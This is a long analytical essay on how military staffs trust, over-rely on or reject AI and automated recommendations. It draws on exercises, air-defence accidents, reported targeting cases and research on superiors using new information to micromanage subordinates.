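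That was a reasonable test of whether data could travel from a drone to a gun, but a poor test of whether anyone should trust the label, because the software had been trained on the same wrecks it then had to find. In a real battle, a system that reports wrecks as tanks would waste shells on vehicles that were already destroyed. Ellis expected target recognition to make the division faster but could not say by how much, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

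The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026) describes the trials' growth to two brigades in May 2026. In July they grew to about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert, where a reporter spent four days and spoke to dozens of soldiers for DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). The soldiers liked the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications, but complained that equipment overheated, connections dropped and some applications did not show all the data they needed.

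Missing data is the most troubling of these faults for anyone receiving a recommendation. A staff officer notices a dead radio at once, but a target list drawn from half the available reports may look complete.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that the Army's test command wrote evaluations after several of the trials and included users' observations. The evaluation of a trial in January and February 2026 noted advances in AI applications, but GAO's summary gives no error rate and no count of recommendations that soldiers rejected.

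### Who questioned the output

| Exercise | Who questioned the output | Rank or group pressure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| War College, 18 July 2025 | The players, thirty minutes in | One player cited the machine's approval; ranks not given | Researchers' description |
| War College, 1 July 2025 | The facilitator noticed the missing topic | None reported | Researchers' description |
| COA-GPT | Nobody; the feedback was scripted | None possible | Scores from simulated battles |
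| DASH 2 | Battle managers, and later a general | None reported | Data on performance, workload and teamwork |
| DASH 3 | Organisers and evaluators | Deliberate time pressure; no effect of rank reported | Speed and validity of plans |
| Next Generation Command and Control | Soldiers and the division commander, mostly about equipment and data | None reported | Army evaluations with users' observations |

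Few of these organisers were looking for pressure, so "none reported" does not mean there was none. The battle managers in DASH 2 criticised the tools freely, but they were often talking to developers who sat next to them and wanted to hear complaints, and no commander had already endorsed the recommendation. At the desert exercise, the Army's acting chief of staff told reporters that some failures were welcome, which probably made it easier for soldiers to be frank about the hardware.

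Exercises that organisers already run could show whether crews' trust in AI recommendations is calibrated. Planning software can log each recommendation and whether the operator accepted, changed or dismissed it, and evaluators in DASH 3 already judged which plans were valid. Combining the logs with such judgements would show how often crews accepted valid and invalid plans.

The effect of rank is harder to study, but a capstone exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College might offer a way. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the exercise, in which a language model played the headquarters above the students. In another game, described separately in Small Wars Journal (2026), students had two hours of training that included how to override the software, so they knew they were allowed to disagree with it. Instructors could combine these ideas by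 planting a mistake in an order from above, telling half the students that a general's staff wrote it and the other half that a machine did, and counting how many in each group queried it.

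## Cases from operations in which machine output was accepted or rejected

Reports from operations cover pressures of rank and danger that experiments and exercises mostly leave out. Official investigators studied some cases closely, but accounts of the most recent ones depend largely on anonymous officials. The two oldest cases involve air-defence systems that predate modern AI, but they raise much the same problem, because the system helps identify an aircraft and a person may have only moments to decide whether the identification is right.

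### USS Vincennes, 1988

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, helps sailors identify them and guides the ship's own missiles against any that threaten it. USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry it. On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq war, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

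Later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The system's data showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, making the plane look like an attacker.

A warship's captain cannot read every console during a fight and has to rely on spoken reports. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on the crew's mistaken reports when he decided to fire. Having several people involved did little to prevent the error, because they had all been primed to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend.

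Algorithm aversion may be the wrong name for this case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information in front of them, and misreading an altitude under stress is different from deciding to distrust the machine.

The main dispute is how much the software was to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, treats the Vincennes as one of four cases in which software made an accident more likely, with choices by procurement officials and contractors playing a central role. It accepts that human error also contributed. Both explanations could be right, because a system can record the correct altitude and still display it in a way that a frightened person misreads.

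### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system does a similar job on land. Its radar detects and identifies a target and feeds a computer control station that manages the launch. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as automated operation that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches in total, so nearly one in five brought down a friendly aircraft.

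When the Tornado was hit, the batteries were in automatic mode, in which they fire unless somebody stops them. The Army then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the F-18. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that in some of the friendly-fire incidents, the system could not fire by itself, and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. These operators had the power to refuse, which is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop".

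Patriot operators were taught to rely on the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics complained that training consisted of rote drills instead of exercises in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given everyone reason to be confident in it. One assessment quoted by CSET describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". An operator who accepted Patriot's identification was therefore also trusting the superiors who had taught them to rely on it.

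A report by the think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the two shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar view in 2005. *Machine Failing* disagrees about the remedy, arguing that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the computer malfunction. It attributes the malfunction to a lack of contact during development between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

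That objection is partly right, because better training cannot stop software from misidentifying an aircraft, and an operator with a few seconds and one screen may have no independent way to notice. But a crew that expected occasional mistakes could have looked for other evidence when there was time. The Army's extra safeguard depended on crews doing this, and their training had not prepared them for it.

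### How the Navy and the Army organised human control

The CSET study compares the two systems because their automatic functions are so similar. Both can identify aircraft automatically or let a person do it manually, and both can fire without human action while letting a person halt the attack. The two services had different habits in using these functions.

| | Navy: Aegis | Army: Patriot |
|---|---|---|
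| Who identifies an aircraft | Several qualified sailors, who can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode | The system, under 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement the default |
| What training stressed | Equipment can fail, and sailors carry the responsibility | Speed and drill, according to critics |
| Notable failure | In 1988, the crew misread correct data | In 2003, operators let wrong identifications stand |

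Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organisations can build automation bias into the way they use a technology, and that no arrangement removes the risk of accidents. The table supports both points. It doesn't show which service had the safer approach, because that would require the number of correct decisions each made, and the disasters happened 15 years apart in different conditions. The services also had different problems. Patriot has to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, so the Army may have preferred automation because of the threat and not because it trusted computers more.

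Some of the evidence for the Navy's culture also dates from after the accident. The Aegis training manual that CSET quotes is from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it can't establish what that crew had learned. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If time is short and there is still no correct reply, it tells sailors to assume that the contact is an enemy. Doubting the machine therefore doesn't always make people slower to shoot, because a sailor who distrusts a "civilian" reading may fall back on this rule when one who trusts the reading might hold fire.

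A more recent accident suggests the Navy's emphasis on human judgement does not protect its crews from over-reliance either. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, targeted two of the Navy's own Super Hornet fighters over the Red Sea and shot one down. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working. The two jets were marked "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the ship thought every friendly aircraft had already landed.

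The investigators blamed both the captain, who had lost his awareness of the situation, and the team in the ship's combat centre, which "was unable to help him regain it" (report quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). They judged the decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent.

The headquarters above was also slow to act. A legal officer with the carrier strike group noticed friendly tracks where the group had believed there was an enemy missile, and someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Superiors can interfere too much, but here the headquarters had new and vital information and should have intervened at once.

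### Lavender

The best-known reports of officers approving an AI system's targets without much thought come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Its account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the charge that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" in the early days of the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

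The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify terrorists. It told reporters that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over how officers behaved. The official reply describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they said happened on busy days. Both could be true, because an officer can approve a target in 20 seconds despite a rule requiring independent examination if nobody enforces the rule. Records of how long each target stayed open on an officer's screen, and of what else the officer opened, would settle much of the disagreement, but neither side has published any.

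A commander might reasonably approve a target in twenty seconds if a trusted analyst had spent an hour on it beforehand. The allegation is serious because it includes the claim that nobody had done so. According to +972, the check consisted mainly of confirming that the target was a man, which would catch an error only if the system had marked a woman. If 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong, an officer working at that speed could approve 1,000 of them in under six hours, including roughly 100 people who should not have been on the list.

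It is also unclear whose failure this would be. +972 reported that the army had authorised officers to rely on Lavender after a manual check of a sample found it about 90 percent accurate. If that is right, the officers were relying on their headquarters' decision that the error rate was acceptable, rather than skipping a check their superiors expected. That decision deserves more scrutiny than the 20 seconds. The Israeli personnel who were warier of AI in an experiment faced no such policy.

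### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest published example of a machine's mistake moving through a chain of command comes from the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) reported, citing four people familiar with the episode, that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a chatbot's error.

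An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that the analyst had AI write up this conclusion in the format of a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

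Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more deeply into the report only just before the operation and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship sailed on.

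The handovers show where the machine's part dropped out of sight.

| From | To | What they passed on | Could the recipient see the chatbot's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Analyst | A conclusion about the cargo | Yes |
| Analyst | Readers across the military | A report in the standard format | Apparently not |
| Commanders | Boarding party and aircrews | Orders to prepare | Probably not |
| Analyst's report and its underlying intelligence | Officials who re-examined it | The evidence for the claim | Yes, eventually |

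Things seem to have gone wrong when the analyst turned the chatbot's answer into a formal report. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer who receives such a product tends to assume, usually sensibly, that a trained person has weighed the sources. The format had become credible through years of reports written by people, and it made the chatbot's answer seem credible too.

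Distance probably made this worse. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Special Operations Command Pacific covers a different part of the world from US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. Many of the people who acted on the report had presumably never met its author. People who don't know an analyst have little to judge a report by except the document itself, whereas a commander who does can remember that the analyst is careless, or phone to ask where a claim came from.

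*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. There is no account of whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out, or of how certain the chatbot's answer was. If the chatbot answered that the cargo "could" include nuclear components, that doubt may have disappeared when the analyst used AI a second time to produce the finished report.

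It also matters why officials re-examined the intelligence. If every boarding requires such a review, the safeguard worked, though late, but if the review happened only because one suspicious officer asked a question, US forces were lucky. Keating points out that CNN's report doesn't explain how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding it, but this looks like a garbled version of CNN's account, in which the analyst wrote the report and officials later examined it.

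Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is likely, but the evidence does not quite establish it, because nobody has described what checks the analyst made or what contrary evidence was available. Blind delegation is a better description, because an intelligence analyst's job includes finding out whether a claim this serious is true before sending it to people with weapons, whatever the analyst thinks of chatbots.

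Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI there were bad intelligence officers who did not tell their colleagues how uncertain their data was, or even ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Her description of the risk seems right to me, but it also means that removing the chatbot would not have fixed an analyst's carelessness.

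One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". This is an opinion about how China would have responded, and there is some reason to doubt it. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a personal newsletter, recalls a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme. That seizure did not lead to war. Boarding a Chinese ship during a war with Iran could have been far more dangerous, but the most likely result was probably a severe diplomatic crisis. The earlier seizure may also have made the chatbot's claim easier to believe, because the claim resembled a recent real case.

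### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Keating puts the dead at more than 150, mostly children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. The two figures may be consistent, since the first counts all the dead and the second only children, but neither is an agreed official toll.

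The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day with the help of Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but checking the school could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners can prepare a list long before a war begins. Preparing early adds the risk that a building's use will change after it is listed.

Press reports citing US officials list outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as causes. Outdated data can cause a disaster without any AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located the wrong building and their databases failed to show the embassy's current address. Software can spread such an error faster, but the error still depends on someone failing to correct the record.

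The warnings bear most directly on trust between people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. If the note sat in a database that nobody searched, the headquarters needed better connections between its records. If an officer read it and a superior dismissed it, or if the officer assumed that Maven had newer information, the problem was whose information people trusted. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

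Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that a program works as designed if it accurately displays an old record. Even so, officers may have been wrong to rely on the display. Palantir has since changed Maven to re-check the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, which suggests that the company saw something to improve, though not that it accepts blame.

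Even the suppliers may not know what their software contributed. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, stressed that a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could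 barely find people to do it. A headquarters without enough experienced targeting officers may have nobody who knows how to carry out an order to verify everything.

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by late November 2026. Until it does, it is reasonable to believe that old intelligence contributed to the strike. The claim that officers trusted Maven too much is plausible but remains an allegation.

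### Which cases become public

Bad strikes and cancelled boardings make news, but an analyst's decision to delete a detection that is really a lorry does not. A correct decision to accept a detection of a rocket launcher is reported only when a commander wants to promote the software. Defense One reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, credits faster AI-enabled intelligence with making possible missions that could not have happened years ago. Without details of those missions, outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed or how often officers had to correct it.

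Error rates cannot be estimated from the cases that reach the press. Suppose that one headquarters acts on 1,000 machine recommendations and gets 10 wrong, while another acts on 100 and gets 5 wrong. A reporter who found every mistake would have twice as many stories about the first headquarters, although its error rate was 1 percent and the second's was 5 percent.

Wrongly rejecting good advice is particularly hard to detect. If an officer dismisses a correct warning and nothing happens, there may be no reason to investigate, and if an attack follows, the enemy gets most of the blame. People tend to remember the successful rejections. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov was right, and some people credit him with saving the world. But he kept his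 superiors from judging the warning for themselves, and the same choice would look very different if the missiles had been real. Public cases therefore probably make over-reliance look more common, relative to aversion, than it is.

Anonymous accounts also have problems. Nearly all of the many articles about the Chinese ship repeat CNN's four sources, so the number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. People who disclose a secret operation may want to prevent another mistake or shift the blame to another command. They may also have seen only part of what happened. The Lavender officers, for example, could describe their own work accurately without knowing how other units behaved.

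The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before. If so, the ship incident is unusual mainly because the mistake led to aircraft being launched. The earlier errors could be more useful to study, since someone presumably caught them at a desk, and nobody has published how.

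## Evidence that better information leads superiors to interfere

In most of the operational cases, a mistake got through because people did not check it. Intrusive interference is the opposite failure, in which a headquarters takes over decisions it should have left to subordinates. Major Salvatore Corrado describes how this happens in a 2025 thesis, summarised in a U.S. Army list of papers on mission command. A senior commander with enough live data to follow a distant unit sees its commander use some initiative and depart slightly from what the senior commander expected, and feels compelled to step in. If this happens often enough, subordinates trust their superiors less and lose the habit of deciding for themselves.

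Some parts of Corrado's argument have better support than others. Superiors can certainly see far more than they used to, and several accounts describe them intervening because of what they saw. There is much less evidence that subordinates then learn to wait for instructions.

### Command at a distance before drone video

Mission command may have developed partly because communications were poor. McMullen (2020), in *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian staff-college paper, points out that Prussian commanders lacked the technical means to control dispersed forces during a battle, so they had to leave decisions to the officers on the spot. If that was the main reason for delegating, each improvement in communications weakens the reason to delegate. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes a 1996 prediction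 that mission command would die out with the last non-digital company command.

But superiors don't need good information to centralise. DeLeon (2021), in *Eliminating Micromanagement and Embracing a Mission Command Culture*, blames French command methods for part of the defeat of 1940. French infantry advanced in bounds behind artillery fire, and senior commanders kept tight control to keep the two coordinated. Junior commanders therefore had little freedom to react when German tanks broke through. Yet the French commander-in-chief's headquarters had no radio and depended on the telephone and motorcycle couriers. French generals centralised because their doctrine required it, not because they had good information. DeLeon's work is a student thesis based on standard histories, and France had many other problems in 1940.

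McMullen, drawing on the naval historian Andrew Gordon, says that the British fleet at Jutland in 1916 had come to rely on new radio signalling, which then failed under jamming. This is evidence that depending on instructions from above is dangerous, but it doesn't show that radio led admirals to interfere.

The war in Afghanistan in 2001 is a clearer case. General Tommy Franks commanded it from Florida, while the commander of the air campaign had moved to the region. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Franks or senior members of the Florida staff often decided whether to approve particular strikes, which significantly affected the pace of the campaign. The practice became known as "reach-forward". *Air Power Against Terror* (Lambeth, 2005), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that strict rules of engagement and a bottleneck in approving targets often caused forces to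 miss brief opportunities to attack. Drones and other sensors were giving the same headquarters unprecedented round-the-clock awareness of the enemy at the time.

Armed Forces Journal's *Air Heads* quotes Franks as saying that the shared picture let headquarters give guidance "without doing the tactical work of subordinate commanders", but accuses him of "ushering in a new era of micromanagement".

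This is the best documented of the episodes, but the sources aren't neutral. The US Air Force funded Lambeth's study, and its officers were the ones waiting for approval. Missing a chance to strike is also a loss only if the target was the right one. And if the rules of engagement reserved certain strikes for Franks, then he was commanding slowly, and perhaps badly, when he withheld approval, but he wasn't interfering with someone else's decision.

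### What officers in Iraq described

The most detailed evidence comes from Iraq. *Nanomanagement* (Sowers, 2011), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, reports interviews with 52 mid-career American and British officers who had completed a total of 72 deployments between 2003 and 2008, when both armies acquired a great deal of new equipment. "Nanomanagement" is Sowers's term for superiors using technology to control all their subordinates in ever finer detail, including people several levels below them.

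In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Nanomanagement a Challenge to Those Combating Terrorism*, Sowers, a US Army officer, describes watching a general in Baghdad in the summer of 2006 use drone video to direct air and ground forces against a target 20 miles away. The general gave orders as specific as "Follow that second truck" and kept asking a legal officer whether there was hostile intent. The account is first-hand but comes from only one witness. Sowers doesn't report what the forces near the target thought of the orders, how the operation ended, or whether a strike there needed a general's approval anyway.

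The officers whom Sowers interviewed reacted very differently to different technologies.

| Technology | What superiors gained | How officers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle trackers | Each unit's position on a digital map | Mostly welcomed them; one American officer described a superior using them for control |
| Drone video | A view of what soldiers were doing | Those who could watch it praised it; many of those on camera resented it |
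| Email, chat, video calls and shared planning software | The ability to ask for more, and sooner | Almost all saw costs; 47 of the 52 said demands for information had grown |

Trackers saved subordinates the trouble of reporting their positions and showed them where friendly units were. They even made some superiors less intrusive. With a tracker, one American officer was "a little more hands off" and took more risks, because the officer could see where everyone was and ask fewer, more pointed questions.

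Drone video tended to prompt questions from superiors. An officer said that if superiors saw a unit slow down on the video, they would call to ask why. A British officer's troops heard after an operation that someone two levels up had noticed their poor firing positions. In 2003 and 2004, one American company never received the direct video, while everyone from the brigade commander down offered opinions as they watched small teams move about.

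The same American officer found things much better in 2007 and 2008. By then the company had the video and could tell the drone's pilots what it needed to see. The battalion and brigade watched too but rarely interfered. The officer thought this was because people had heard horror stories about generals running firefights, and because most of those in the command post had been on the ground themselves. If this is typical, the urge to interfere is strongest when a technology is new, as AI still is in many headquarters.

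The demand for reports did not fade in the same way. One officer did not have to write any plans for higher headquarters on a first deployment. On the second, a plan began at six pages and grew to 22.

Sowers had expected the British officers to report more trust than the Americans because their army had a longer tradition of mission command. They did not, and once British superiors had the new tools, they used them for control much as American superiors did. Personality seemed to matter more than tradition, since some superiors in each army interfered and others with the same equipment didn't.

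### How far to trust the interviews

Sowers interviewed officers attending mid-career courses, all of whom had stayed in the army. The interviews therefore missed anyone who had resigned over a lack of autonomy, and probably understate the resentment. However, Sowers had published an article criticising nanomanagement before finishing the thesis, which could have influenced the questions or how Sowers interpreted the answers.

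Most of these officers also felt trusted by their superiors (34 of the 46 who answered the question). This fits the 2015 US Army survey, in which most soldiers were satisfied with their latitude but some complained of micromanagement.

The effect of the technology is hard to separate from the effect of the war. During the 2003 invasion, units moved fast and had little monitoring equipment and wide freedom. By 2008 they had much more equipment, but their work had also become more routine and easier to measure. Sowers concluded that superiors had more reason to interfere as the war became more predictable. That may be true, but the added equipment could also explain the interference.

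The evidence for the last step in Corrado's account is thin, as the single story about a tracker shows. An American officer at a checkpoint sent soldiers to help a convoy that had just been attacked. Within a minute, a headquarters three levels up called to ask why they were moving and ordered them back. McMullen retells this to illustrate how digital systems stifle initiative, and mentions the "Mother May I" timidity that the Marine general James Mattis has described in forces that know someone is watching. But some of the senior enlisted soldiers were angry and, the officer said, wanted to ignore the order, which suggests they had not yet learned to wait for permission.

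Sowers predicts that subordinates who think their superiors know more will ask for guidance on things they used to decide themselves. The prediction is sensible, but testing it would require counting how often units asked for permission before and after their superiors could watch them.

### When a superior should step in

The checkpoint story also doesn't show that the headquarters was wrong. Another unit may already have been on its way to the convoy, or the attack may have been meant to draw soldiers away from the checkpoint. The order was legitimate supervision if the headquarters knew something like this, but interference if it had only seen icons move unexpectedly, and the officer at the checkpoint couldn't tell which was the case.

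The usual argument for delegation is that the soldiers on the spot know things about the fight that their headquarters doesn't. Drone video can partly reverse this, as it did for a British brigade headquarters that had cameras overhead day and night on its officers' second tour. A brigade officer told Sowers that the staff could see the enemy's firing positions better than the commander on the ground. They exerted "almost a tactical control" from 20 kilometres away, and the officer thought this was "absolutely the right thing to do".

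The officer may well have been right, because the brigade had vital information that the commander lacked. However, this account comes from the people who intervened, and the brigade could have passed on what it saw and left the decision to the commander. A camera shows where people are standing, but not how tired a platoon is or what it has just heard from a shopkeeper. An American officer complained that superiors trusted the view from 3,000 feet more than reports from the ground.

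McMullen adds that in 2003 some American brigades knew better where a battalion's units were than the battalion's own headquarters did. Such a brigade would be tempted to direct those units itself, but it may be better to give the battalion the same information.

### Whether AI will draw decisions upward

A general with a drone feed can follow only one firefight at a time, which has limited how much generals can interfere. Software could remove that limit by comparing every unit's movements with the plan and alerting the general to each deviation. It could also recommend a correction before the unit's own commander had reported anything.

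Captain Stephanie Albanese argues in a 2025 paper that if AI gives every echelon the same information at once, senior commanders will see less need to leave decisions to people further forward, and may sacrifice mission command for speed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* likewise predicts that a seemingly "omniscient operational picture" will tempt senior leaders to interfere. It cites the French Army's observation that some centralising digital tools can slow down or discourage subordinates' initiative.

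Fear of blame could also tempt superiors to interfere. Sowers argued that a superior who has a monitoring tool and doesn't use it may have to answer for what a subordinate did. AI would increase this risk if the log showed that the software had flagged the problem an hour earlier. A cautious general might then intervene just to avoid blame.

Others expect AI to help subordinates more. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald, in another of the papers on the U.S. Army's list, argues that a common picture lets subordinate commanders act independently while staying aware of what everyone else is doing. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander uses small drones, satellite data and terrain models to find the ground that protects the flank, and sends a platoon there. The platoon leaders refine algorithmic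 suggestions about where to engage the enemy and issue their own orders.

Jensen and Kwon conclude that AI augments mission command without replacing it. They think soldiers will state a purpose and its limits to a machine much as they do to a subordinate, which will work only if soldier and machine share enough points of reference. They rely on doctrine and an imagined scenario, not data. The scenario makes it believable that a company could make more of its own decisions. But the battalion above it would presumably have the same data and algorithms, and Jensen and Kwon don't explain why the battalion wouldn't interfere.

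Electronic warfare is probably the best argument that AI will end up supporting decentralised command, at least against a capable enemy. If the enemy jams the links between headquarters, a unit with its own software can continue, while one that waits for recommendations from above can't. The argument is weaker for operations like those in Iraq, where the links mostly worked.

Whether AI leads superiors to interfere may depend largely on whether it works more like a tracker or more like drone video. A reliable summary could spare a superior from having to call a subordinate with a question, while an alert that a company is forty minutes behind schedule would prompt a call. The same software could easily do both, depending on what the headquarters asks it to report.

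China's armed forces would make a useful comparison because they have less experience of delegating decisions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western forces may be better able to use AI to empower subordinates, but adds that some Chinese military thinkers now advocate more local initiative supported by new technology. This is a second-hand report of what a few people have written, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese generals would allow in a war. The British officers' experience is a reason to be wary of such comparisons, since their superiors used new tools for control despite a strong doctrine of delegation.

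### Condensing upward and distilling downward

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, offer the most developed scheme for using AI to support decentralised command. They propose deliberately giving echelons unequal information, with detailed data flowing up from the field and short guidance flowing back down. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse.

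The first half of the scheme is condensation, in which software turns raw video, messages and reports into structured records that other programs can search. For example, it might label the roads and buildings in drone imagery, or link a vehicle to the places and people connected with it.

Distillation then turns those records into a form a particular commander can use. The commander first names a few questions that matter most to the decision, such as whether a supply route is still open. Programs monitor the data for answers, rank possible courses of action and write short summaries. In Matei and Reed's example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander receives one warning that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommendation for an alternative within four hours.

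If software compiled the reports, subordinates would spend less time writing them, a burden that the officers in Iraq described at length. Short messages would suit units with weak or jammed connections. Automated reporting might also shrink headquarters staffs. McMullen cites figures showing that British and American tactical headquarters were over 25 percent larger in 2003 than in 1991, because they had much more information to process.

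The scheme does less to prevent interference. Matei and Reed concede that greater visibility can tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision". Yet their scheme would give higher headquarters access to the full depth of the battlefield while showing tactical teams only what they needed to act. Officers in Iraq most resented a similar arrangement, in which the brigade kept the video and the company had none. A battalion commander who has only the distilled message would also find it hard to argue with a superior who can open all 40 reports.

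Matei and Reed propose measuring whether the scheme works partly by how quickly data leads to a decision. They cite a West Point simulation in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. But a headquarters could achieve the same gain by taking the decision away from the subordinate. They would also gauge commanders' trust by how often they adopt recommendations, though a headquarters that forwarded every recommendation unchecked would get a perfect score on this measure.

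### When two headquarters get different advice

Interference and blind delegation could reinforce each other, most obviously when a superior's software contradicts a subordinate's plan. The argument below is not a finding, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a division must cross a river at one of two sites. Its software recommends the southern site, and the corps's software recommends the northern one. Both systems may be working correctly. The corps may have newer intelligence, or it may have asked which crossing best helps the whole corps, while the division asked where it would lose fewer soldiers. Even two headquarters using the same product could get different answers if they entered different priorities.

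Now assume that both are trying to answer the same question and that their errors are independent. The corps picks the better site 90 percent of the time. The division's software is right 80 percent of the time on its own, but a staff that checks its advice carefully raises this to 92 percent.

| What the division's staff does | How often the division is right | How often the corps is right when they disagree |
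|---|---|---|
| Checks the software's advice | 92% | 44% |
| Passes it on unchecked | 80% | 69% |

If the staff checks carefully, a corps that always overrules the division makes the result slightly worse. But constant overruling gives the staff little reason to spend half the night checking a recommendation. Once the staff stops checking, the corps is right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements. Its commander can then cite this as proof that the division needed watching, even though the corps's interference helped cause the staff's carelessness.

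The cycle can also start at the lower headquarters. If the corps catches the division forwarding a machine's mistake that nobody had checked, the corps commander has a good reason to look more closely next time, but it is hard to know when to stop. Research on command without AI provides some support for this part of the argument. McMullen cites the scholar Eitan Shamir's view that superiors who distrust their subordinates and constantly monitor them make them feel powerless, which then appears to confirm the distrust.

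A division might also avoid quarrels by finding out what the corps's software recommends and proposing that. The corps would then lose an independent check on its software, though an observer might conclude from the constant agreement that trust between the two headquarters was excellent.

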